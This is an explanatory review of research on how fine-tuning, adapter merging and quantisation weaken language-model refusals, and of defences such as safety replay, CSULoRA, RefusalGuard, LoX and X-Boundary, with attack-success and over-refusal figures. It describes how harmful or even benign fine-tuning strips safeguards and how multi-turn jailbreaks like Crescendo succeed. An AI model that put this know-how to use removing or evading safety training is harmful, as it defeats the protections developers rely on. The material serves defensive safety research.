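Even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety when the training examples concern refusals. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found that preference tuning reduced over-refusal but also sharply raised attack success.

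### Several tasks in a row

Developers often adapt a model more than once. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code generation, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. For each task, they trained a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices and merged it into the model before training the next adapter.

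Attack success rose in every order even on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. On 240 such requests from HarmBench, the average rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

The order of the tasks mattered. Attack success rose only to 10.4% after Llama was trained on science questions as the first task, but it was 43.3% and 52.1% at the end of the two orders that put science questions last. A developer who tested each task adapter separately on the original model could badly underestimate their combined effect.

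The models also refused fewer harmless requests. Llama's over-refusal rate on a difficult part of OR-Bench fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, averaged over the six orders. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, and a developer who didn't check the harmful requests might see this as an improvement.

### Replaying safety examples

The most obvious protection is replay, which means mixing some safety examples into the data for each new task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 were plain harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers. They used these examples in two ways, separately and together:

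loss = task loss + β × error on the stored replies + α × squared difference from the original model's logits

Logits are the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. With β at 1 and α at 0, the model learns the stored replies, as in ordinary supervised training. With α at 1 and β at 0, it learns to match the original model's predictions on the same text, which is called distillation. These are averages over three of the task orders:

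| Model | Later training | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, hard OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
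| Llama 3 8B | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but it acted as new safety training and made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless prompts in the last column. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. This largely preserved Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but it left Mistral answering about half of those requests, as it had before.

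Distillation looks like the natural choice for someone who has already added a refusal adapter, provided that the teacher is the patched model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test this, because their teachers were the original chat models. Supervised replay would suit a model whose refusals were too weak to begin with, though the mix of examples has to be chosen carefully. When the researchers used both kinds of replay on Mistral, a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts cut over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts by 11 and 15 percentage points in two of the task orders. Attack success rose by 5 points in one of those orders and 1 point in the other.

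None of the replay methods noticeably hurt performance on the new tasks. Mistral's code score, for example, was between 53 and 54 with every method. But all the safety tests used fixed requests, with no adaptive attacker. Replaying plain requests may restore refusals of such requests but leave the model weaker against jailbreaks than before.

As in Lan and colleagues' experiments, how far the refusal direction rotated was a poor predictor of safety. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone rotated the direction by about 43° and made the model less safe. Supervised replay rotated it by about 44° and nearly eliminated harmful answers. Distillation rotated it by only 13° and left attack success near its original level.

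### Limiting where the new update can act

A developer can restrict the task adapter instead of adding data. During training, SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module meant to keep the new update out of directions that safety depends on. After training, an older method called SafeLoRA replaces parts of the adapter with their projections onto directions that alignment training used.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, soften SafeLoRA's approach. For each matrix, they subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of the chat model, which gives the change made by alignment. They find the main input and output directions of that change and use them to split the finished adapter into four parts. One part lies in both sets of directions, two lie in only one set, and one lies in neither. CSULoRA keeps the part in both sets unchanged and multiplies each of the others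 by

1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ = energy of that part ÷ (energy of the part in both sets + 5% of the total energy)

Energy means the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the part in both sets has an energy of 10, the two mixed parts have 20 each, and the part outside has 50. The denominator is 10 + 5 = 15. The outside part has a λ of 3.3 and shrinks to 23% of its size, while the mixed parts shrink to 43%. The whole adapter shrinks to about 45% of its original size.

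To test this, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small chat models on 19,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. They measured attack success on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, and how well the models followed detailed instructions, which was the intended skill:

| Method | Attack success, Llama 3.2 3B | Instructions, Llama | Attack success, Gemma 3 4B | Instructions, Gemma |
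|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA did best by far on Llama and narrowly beat SafeLoRA on Gemma. It kept more than half of Llama's gain in following instructions and all of Gemma's. SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama and not at all on Gemma. But the other methods ran with default settings, and changing the settings can affect results a lot. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that raising one SafeLoRA threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cut attack success on their fine-tuned Mistral from 77.5% to 50.4%. On their Llama model, SafeLoRA cut attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%.

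Marchenko Breneur and colleagues counted successful attacks by searching replies for common refusal phrases, so a safe reply without such a phrase would count as a success. They also trained each model with a single seed. It is unclear how much of CSULoRA's benefit comes from choosing the right directions and how much from making the adapter smaller. Comparing it with shrinking the whole adapter evenly by the same amount would help separate the two. The change made by alignment also includes everything the model learned about being a chat assistant, so much of what CSULoRA treats as safety-related may have little to do with refusals.

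Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, takes nearly the opposite view of which changes are dangerous. CSULoRA preserves changes that resemble those made by alignment, whereas RefusalGuard penalises any change along the refusal directions. It leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small low-rank edits to the activations, with the loss

task loss + λ × |part of each edit that lies in the refusal directions|²

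RefusalGuard edits a model's activations with a penalty that protects refusals, leaving the edits free to change everything else. Asif and Amiri tested it by training on ten harmful examples. Attack success on AdvBench was 70.5% with plain LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard for Llama 3.1 8B, and 69.0% and 1.3% for Gemma 2 9B. Editing activations without the penalty also damaged Llama's refusals quickly, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the protection.

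The protection reduced accuracy on maths problems. Llama scored 67.0% with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA, while Gemma scored 60.4% and 70.5% respectively. Asif and Amiri call the loss modest, but a developer fine-tuning to improve maths might disagree. A model that learned nothing from the ten examples would do well on the main test, because it would keep all its refusals.

A refusal adapter might also create refusals outside the directions that RefusalGuard protects. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, removing the refusal direction from the original Llama model eliminated 69% of refusals. After supervised replay, they recalculated the direction from the new model, and removing it eliminated only 6%. They looked at a single layer, so refusals may have come to depend on another direction or layer. A developer would at least need to calculate the protected directions from the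 patched model, and even then RefusalGuard might miss some of what the patch had added.

### Strengthening refusals before release

Replay, SaLoRA and RefusalGuard work only if whoever does the later training uses them, and CSULoRA works only if someone corrects the adapter afterwards. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can skip all four methods.

LoX, the method that Perin and colleagues propose, therefore acts before release. It takes the strongest directions of the safety update and exaggerates them:

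new weights = pretrained weights + safety update + α × strongest part of the safety update

In the main experiment on Llama 2 7B, α was 1.25 and the strongest part of the update consisted of six directions per matrix, so the update became 2.25 times as large along those six. This required no further training. Perin and colleagues chose six because those directions alone were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety.

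They then fine-tuned the model on several datasets and tested it on 100 plain harmful requests. They also tried mixing safety examples into the later training, at 2.5% of the data for the three harmless sets and 3% for the harmful one:

| Later training | No protection | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
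| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX worked well in every case, and the model still learned maths almost as well as before. But mixing a few safety examples into harmless fine-tuning data worked at least as well, and LoX had a clear advantage only when the data was harmful.

LoX was also less effective on other models. On Mistral 7B, it lowered attack success after training on Alpaca only from 69% to 66%, or from 80% to 77% in a version with less safety training. Those differences could easily be chance, since the test used 100 requests. In a Llama model aligned on 22,500 examples instead of 65,600, LoX raised attack success after one kind of harmful fine-tuning from 69.3% to 81.3%. Exaggerating the update too far also makes a model write nonsense, which limited α to 0.5 for the Mistral version with more safety training.

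LoX would be easy to apply to a refusal adapter, since the developer already has the safety update as a separate low-rank matrix. But Perin and colleagues worked with models aligned on tens of thousands of preference pairs. If a narrow adapter has learned to react to certain words, amplifying it would strengthen that reaction too, and over-refusal could rise sharply.

### Why stock refusals are easy to forget

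The replies used in safety training may also affect how long refusals last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model learns stock refusals quickly and loses them easily because they hardly depend on the request and resemble little else the model writes. About half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions began with the same five words, whereas no opening accounted for more than about 1% of its replies to harmless ones.

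In one study, a model learned a fixed refusal in about 100 training steps, as quickly as it learned an arbitrary sentence unrelated to the request. The gradients for the model's output layer were also similar in length at the start of training, at 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for the arbitrary sentence. The length was only 7.3 for safe replies written for each request.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried replacing stock refusals with explanations of why each request was harmful. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, followed by 10,000 more harmless instructions. These are the shares of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer before and after the second stage:

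| Model | Stock refusals | A chat model's usual replies | Explanations of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Training on explanations gave the lowest final rate for all three models, but every version lost much of its safety. On Qwen, the version trained on explanations lost slightly more than the one trained on stock refusals (30 percentage points against 26), and its final rate was lower only because it started lower. There is stronger evidence that explanations last longer on Llama, where the version trained on them lost 26 points and the one trained on stock refusals lost 38. Explanations are longer and more varied than stock refusals, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't separate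 the effects of length and variety from the effect of the explanation itself.

Preference training didn't stop later fine-tuning from weakening refusals. One Mistral chat model gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the requests after safety training with DPO, and to 75.4% after further fine-tuning on the harmless instructions. A near-perfect score straight after safety training is therefore very weak evidence that refusals will survive more fine-tuning. An adapter trained on a handful of short refusals, like the one in *Before Retrieval Begins*, may be especially easy to undo, although none of these experiments tested an adapter trained on so little data.

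### Merging a refusal adapter with a task adapter

A developer might also train a refusal adapter and a task adapter separately, then add both to the original model:

W becomes W + refusal update + task update

The two adapters' weight changes add exactly, but their effects on behaviour may not, because the refusal adapter was trained on the original model's activations and the task adapter changes those activations. In the earlier toy example, a rank-1 adapter produced a push of 4 on a plain harmful request, and the model needed a push of at least 2 to refuse. If a task adapter in an earlier layer reduced the push to 1.5, the model would no longer refuse, even though the refusal adapter's weights were unchanged.

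The closest evidence comes from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' tests of RESTA, a method that adds a separately calculated safety update to a fine-tuned model. Attack success fell from 60.6% to 5.2% on their Llama model and from 48.9% to 6.5% on Gemma. But instruction-following scores fell to 66.5% and 63.6%, well below those of the models before any fine-tuning. They tested only one strength of safety update, and their task adapters were also trained on harmful examples, so a weaker update might be enough for an adapter trained on a harmless task.

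Training the adapters one after another avoids part of the problem, because the later one can adjust to the earlier one, but the order matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite work by Ung and colleagues in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* also favours putting safety training last. A developer who needs both adapters should therefore probably train the refusal adapter on the model that already contains the task adapter, then repeat the jailbreak and over-refusal tests on the combined model. If another task is added later, the refusal adapter may need retraining, as it would after a new attack is discovered.

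## What robustness costs in memory, speed and usefulness

A developer can retrain a refusal adapter after every new task or attack only if each round takes few resources. Low-rank adapters need little memory, but they save less time than memory. The biggest drawback of a more robust model is often that it starts refusing harmless requests.

### Memory for an 8-billion-weight model

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each. The formula r(d_in + d_out) gives the size of a rank-16 adapter on all of them:

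| Matrices in one layer | Adapter weights |
|---|---|
| Query and output (4,096 in, 4,096 out) | 2 × 131,072 |
| Key and value (4,096 in, 1,024 out) | 2 × 81,920 |
| Three feedforward matrices (4,096 and 14,336) | 3 × 294,912 |
| One layer | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 layers | 41,943,040 |

The adapter has about 0.5% as many weights as the model, which has 8.03 billion. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the adapter takes up 84 MB and a full copy of the model takes up 16 GB.

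Training a weight takes more memory than storing it. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. In a common setup, each trained weight needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the averages, or 16 in all. A frozen weight needs only the memory that stores its value.

| Training method | Frozen weights | Trained weights and optimiser | Total |
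|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, 16-bit model | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB |
| LoRA, rank 128, 16-bit model | 16 GB | 5.4 GB | 21.4 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, 4-bit model | about 4 GB | 0.7 GB | about 4.7 GB |

The 4-bit figure is slightly too low, because the format also stores scales for the rounded values. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights, the frozen model takes 4.5 GB. If the software leaves the embeddings and output layer at 16 bits, the model takes about 6 GB.

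The totals also leave out activations, which LoRA does little to reduce because training still has to pass errors back through the frozen layers. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes training on batches of two examples with up to 1,024 tokens each. At that size, Llama 3.1 8B would calculate up to 263 million output scores per batch. Stored at 32 bits each, these take up about 1 GB, more than the adapter and its optimiser. Longer conversations need more memory.

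Most of the memory saving comes from freezing the model's original weights. Going from rank 16 to rank 128 adds less than 5 GB, so memory is a weak reason to choose a very low rank. Some training methods, such as DPO, circuit breakers and ACT, compare the new model with the original. An adapter can avoid the need for a second copy of the model in these cases, because switching it off restores the original. Full fine-tuning needs another 16 GB for that copy, or a set of saved outputs.

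### Training, patching and replying

LoRA cuts training time by less than it cuts memory use. For each token, full fine-tuning runs the model forwards, passes errors backwards and calculates a gradient for every weight, and these three steps take roughly equal arithmetic. LoRA skips nearly all of the weight gradients, so it saves at most about a third of the arithmetic. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits can cancel some of that saving, because the software has to unpack them each time it uses them.

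The training runs are short. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained rank-16 adapters on refusals in multi-turn conversations. One pass over the data took about 40 minutes for Llama 3 8B on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Training Mistral 7B with gradient ascent, which makes harmful replies less likely, took about an hour.

The time from discovering an attack to shipping a patch is harder to estimate, because published training times leave out the rest of the work. Collecting data may be quick, since Peng and colleagues adapted a classifier using one example of each attack strategy and machine-written imitations. But some methods train on harmful replies, and to get these, Lu and colleagues had to attack another company's chat model and filter the results with a classifier. After training, the developer has to test the patched model, and any compressed version that users will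 run, on new attacks and harmless prompts. If training takes 40 minutes, these other steps probably take most of the time.

An adapter merged into the model's weights adds no delay at inference. If the adapter stays separate, the model calculates the correction for each matrix as it runs. At rank 16 this adds only about 0.5% to the arithmetic, but it takes 448 small extra matrix multiplications per token, and starting that many operations can slow the model by more than 0.5%. Keeping adapters separate lets many of them share one copy of the model. A hundred adapters would take up 8.4 GB, compared with 1.6 TB for a hundred full models. A server can also load adapters only when it needs them. At 20 GB per second, loading an adapter takes about 4 milliseconds and loading a full model takes 0.8 seconds.

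A server that chooses adapters separately for each request could leave out the refusal adapter by mistake. Merging the refusal adapter into the shared model prevents this, but then it has to work with every task adapter, including ones that were absent during its training. Training a separate refusal adapter for each task takes only another 84 MB per adapter, plus the time to train and test it.

### Training cost by objective

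The training objective can change the amount of computation far more than the rank does. The table below compares objectives for one training example, using invented lengths of 300 tokens for a disguised request, 50 for the plain version, 50 for a refusal and 2,000 for a reply with written reasoning. Running one token forwards through the model counts as one unit, and training on one token with LoRA counts as two.

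| Objective | Work for one example | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal example | Train on the request and refusal | 700 |
| Perturbed activations, 10 search steps | Ten search passes, then train | 7,700 |
| Attack search, 10 steps with 100 candidate prompts each | Ten gradients and 1,000 trial prompts, then train | 357,700 |
| ACT | Run the plain request, train on the disguised one | 650 |
| BCT with reasoning | Write a reply to the plain request, train on the disguised request and reply | 6,650 |
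| On-policy consistency, 8 replies | Write, score and train on each reply | 71,600 |

Searching for attacks takes a lot of compute because it involves trying many prompts, while a perturbation of the activations can follow the gradient directly. R2D2 reduces the compute needed by updating only part of its pool of attacks at each step. ReFAT perturbs the activations by removing the refusal direction, so it needs no search for each example and should use an amount of compute much closer to that of ordinary refusal training.

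ACT takes about a tenth of the computation of BCT in this example because its loss doesn't cover the reply. The real gap could be larger, since models write replies one token at a time, which is slower than reading them. For an ordinary chat model with 50-token refusals, BCT would need only 800 units, so ACT's advantage nearly disappears. On-policy training takes the most computation of the consistency methods because the model has to keep writing new replies.

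Preference training uses two replies per prompt but can take only slightly more GPU time than supervised fine-tuning. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 3.8 GPU hours for DPO on a quantised Llama 2 7B, compared with 3.4 for supervised fine-tuning. GPU time also depends on the amount of data, and Mou and colleagues got good results from adapters without adding general examples to protect the model's abilities.

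### What quantisation does to refusals

Quantisation saves memory by rounding the model's weights. At 4 bits, each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. A developer can quantise the model before training the adapter, or quantise the finished model so that it fits on a laptop or phone. Researchers disagree about how quantisation affects refusals.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using models with up to 7 billion weights. Eleven of them used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In seven of the eleven, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of answer quality stayed level or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved all seven.

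*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that the effect of quantization varied by model. Simple 4-bit rounding reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. But the model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that Kaya had started for it (up from 18.0% to 24.2%). Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

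The two papers report opposite effects for the same model and method. When Llama 3.2 3B was quantised with GPTQ, its refusal rate fell by 20.9 points in Kadadekar's tests, while its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's. Both results could be right, because Kadadekar used plain requests and a different judge.

To find out whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, Kaya took the rounding error of every weight and made other versions of the error:

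1. Shuffle it or replace it with random noise of the same size.
2. Reverse its sign.
3. Halve it or double it.

The real rounding error lowered Llama's compliance by 10.3 points, while the six shuffled and random versions lowered it by an average of 1.1. Reversing the error's sign raised compliance slightly, though this could be due to chance. Half the real error still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, but hardly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. The effect therefore seems to come from the particular pattern of rounding, which can't be identified from the number of bits or a quality check.

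In other tests, the size of the change also depended on the format. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits, 19.0% with simple 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ. With 300 requests per test, these differences could be due to chance. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding raised the rate from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of repetitive, incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore reflect less coherent writing.

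Kaya and Kadadekar both found that Q4_K_M, a popular quantization format, caused little change. Kadadekar measured a change in judged refusals of at most 2.7 points, though he still rejected one of six models in that format. Eight bits also look safer than four, but not in every test. Kaya found no significant shift at 8 bits after correcting for multiple tests. But when Chen and colleagues varied Llama 2 7B's decoding settings, average attack success was 24.6% at 16 bits, 34.6% with AWQ at 8 bits and 36.4% at 4 bits.

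A developer should compare each quantised model with its original on a large set of attacks and harmless requests. Measurements inside the model don't replace this comparison, because Kadadekar found that the refusal direction hardly moved even in models that refused far less. Individual prompts are also a poor guide. In Kaya's 8-bit versions, the judged outcome changed for 3–10% of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate.

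### Adapters and 4-bit models

Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model can distort the adapter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the format rounds to multiples of 0.01 and the adapter adds 0.002 to each weight. A weight of 0.032 becomes 0.034, and both round to 0.03, so the correction disappears. A weight of 0.034 becomes 0.036, which rounds to 0.04 instead of 0.03, so the correction becomes five times as large. These errors may average out over millions of weights, but Kaya's results show that the effects of rounding errors on refusals don't always cancel. Keeping the adapter separate at 16 bits avoids the rounding caused by merging.

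Moving an adapter between precisions creates a different problem. The refusal adapter in *Before Retrieval Begins* was trained on a 4-bit model and then moved to the 16-bit original, so it may have learned to compensate for rounding errors that the final model didn't have. The researchers used one recipe and one seed for every model, and the final tests can't show whether training at 16 bits would have worked better.

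Chen and colleagues come closest to testing adapters on quantised models. They used QLoRA, which trains a low-rank adapter on a quantised model, to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on harmless conversations. Attack success on plain harmful requests was 0.3% for the original model and 42.3% afterwards. It was almost as high at 8 bits, at 41.7%, so much of the damage may have come from the fine-tuning instead of the low precision. They then tried to restore the 4-bit model's safety, using replies from the original model as good examples:

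| Repair of the 4-bit model | Attack success | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 3.4 |
| DPO | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.2 |

Q-resafe uses the DPO loss but updates only the weights with the most influence on safety. It took less time than ordinary DPO but did not stop more attacks. At the rank it used, 2,048, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many weights as the matrix itself.

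The DPO result shows that training can restore refusals of plain requests in a 4-bit model. But Chen and colleagues didn't run the same repairs on a 16-bit copy, so we can't tell whether the low precision made the repairs weaker. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that training with quantisation tends to weaken safety, while the results for quantising a finished model are inconclusive. A direct test, which no published study seems to have done, would train the same refusal adapter on 4-bit and 16-bit copies with several seeds, then attack both at the precision users will run.

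### The cost of refusing too much

A patch that takes little compute to train can still make a model less useful. Lu and colleagues showed this by training adapters for Qwen2.5 7B with the circuit-breaker method, first on single harmful requests and then with harmful material from multi-turn attacks added. The last two rows below show their proposed remedy in two steps. Crescendo is an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, and PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful.

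| Training | Attack success, Crescendo | Attack success, ActorAttack | Over-refusal, PHTest | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Single requests | 30% | 63% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| Multi-turn data added | 12% | 15.5% | 43.7% | 20.4% |
| Borderline harmless prompts added | 16% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| Separation loss added | 16% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.4% |

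Adding multi-turn data cut Crescendo's success rate from 30% to 12%, but over-refusal on PHTest rose from about 15% to 44%. The usual tests of ability would not have revealed this rise, because the model's score fell only from 80.7% to 80.4% on school maths and by 0.05 points on MMLU.

Lu and colleagues think this happens because the model represents some harmless requests almost like harmful ones. A question about the health effects of an illegal drug, for instance, shares much of its content with a request for help making it. When circuit breakers disrupt the harmful representations, they disrupt the harmless neighbours too. Their remedy, X-Boundary, therefore trains on helpful answers to borderline requests and adds a loss that separates the two groups:

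separation loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between refusal and borderline activations)

The separation loss uses refusal activations from the model in training and borderline activations from the original model, and it falls to zero when the two are perpendicular. Adding harmless data alone helped less, and too much of it weakened the defence. In tests on other models, adding 500 borderline examples without the separation loss could remove nearly all the protection.

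With both changes, over-refusal on PHTest returned to its level before the multi-turn data was added, and most of the protection remained. Over-refusal was still nearly three times the original model's rate. On Mistral 7B, X-Boundary reduced the rate from 50.0% to 26.3%, about twice the original 13.0%.

The multi-turn training data came from ActorAttack's method, so Crescendo is a reasonably new attack for these adapters. X-Boundary's retained effect on Qwen is 0.96 if ActorAttack counts as the familiar attack and Crescendo as the new one. But Crescendo's success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 test cases, so the difference between 12% and 16% would be two cases. The attacker was also an old model, GPT-3.5. The fall in over-refusal is much better supported, because it appeared on several sets of harmless prompts and on every model tested.

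The 40-minute refusal training also made the model less useful. On Qwen, it cut Crescendo's success rate to 18%, close to the 16% with X-Boundary, but the model refused 46% of safe XSTest prompts and scored four points lower on school maths.

### Starting from safety-critical singular vectors

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, try to limit the loss of usefulness by choosing where in each weight matrix the adapter starts. They use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and look for parts that matter for safety but not for ordinary answers:

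1. Run safety examples through the model and find the 128 main directions in each matrix's output.
2. Do the same with ordinary instructions.
3. Measure how much of each output direction of the matrix lies among the safety directions and how much lies among the ordinary ones.
4. Subtract the ordinary share from the safety share, and build the adapter from the parts with the highest scores.

A direction that lies 70% among the safety directions and 20% among the ordinary ones scores 0.5. A direction with shares of 90% and 85% scores only 0.05, because changing it would probably affect ordinary answers too. The adapter's strengths all start at zero, so the model is initially unchanged.

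Gu and colleagues say this constrains the update to safety-critical parts, but the constraint seems loose. Their adapter has about as many trainable weights as an ordinary adapter of the same rank, which suggests that training can also change the chosen directions.

They tested it on Llama 3 8B with three existing methods. Attack success is an average over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, and usefulness is an average of four scores, including one for answering safe XSTest prompts.

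| Method | Attack success, ordinary LoRA | Attack success, chosen vectors | Usefulness, ordinary LoRA | Usefulness, chosen vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 12.3% | 9.7% | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| CAT (perturbs the input embeddings) | 19.1% | 10.2% | 56.6 | 76.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.6% | 2.5% | 78.7 | 82.1 |

The original model's attack success was 21.1% and its usefulness score was 82.2, so the adapters with chosen vectors lost almost no usefulness under ReFAT and circuit breakers. Choosing the vectors at random gave nearly all of the same improvement in usefulness under CAT, with a score of 76.4, but about a quarter of it under ReFAT, with a score of 80.9. Much of the benefit for CAT therefore seems to come from the different form of adapter rather than from finding the safety-critical parts. The attack results for random vectors under CAT are unreliable because they match those for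 another selection method in every column, which looks like a copying error.

The same paper has some of the better evidence on rank. With ReFAT and the chosen vectors, average attack success fell from 17.3% at rank 8 to 16.0% at rank 16 and 9.7% at rank 128, with little change in usefulness. Rank 1 was enough for the plain requests that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, but resisting several kinds of jailbreak may need more directions. Gu and colleagues also let the rank vary between matrices, which reduced the adapter to less than a third of its size and left attack success at 10.1%. Feedforward matrices got higher ranks than attention matrices, and early layers got higher ranks than later ones.

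### Choices and their costs

The memory savings in this table are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the savings in computation come from the invented example above.

| Choice | Saving | Risk | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 instead of 128 | 4.7 GB in training | More jailbreaks succeed | Weak. Gu and colleagues found a clear trend, but on one model, and other studies got good results at low rank. |
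| Query and value matrices only | About 0.6 GB in training at rank 16 | The adapter can't correct the feedforward layers | Weak. Such adapters have stopped many attacks, but few studies compare placements against jailbreaks. |
| Refusal examples instead of perturbed activations | About nine tenths of the computation | The model learns templates and over-refuses | Moderate for over-refusal, weaker for new attacks. |
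| ACT instead of BCT on a reasoning model | About nine tenths of the computation | Some loss of general ability | Moderate for reasoning models. BCT did better on ordinary chat models. |
| Single requests without multi-turn data | Less data to collect | Attacks spread over a conversation succeed | Fairly strong. Lu and colleagues found this on three models. |
| No borderline harmless prompts | 50–500 fewer examples in X-Boundary | Much more over-refusal | Fairly strong. Several studies agree, though the remedy can let more attacks through. |
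| 4-bit model during adapter training | About 12 GB | The adapter fits rounding errors that the final model may not have | Very weak. A comparison with a 16-bit model is missing. |
| 4-bit version of the finished model | About 12 GB when running | Refusals change in either direction | Fairly strong that changes occur. Nothing tested so far reliably predicts which way. |
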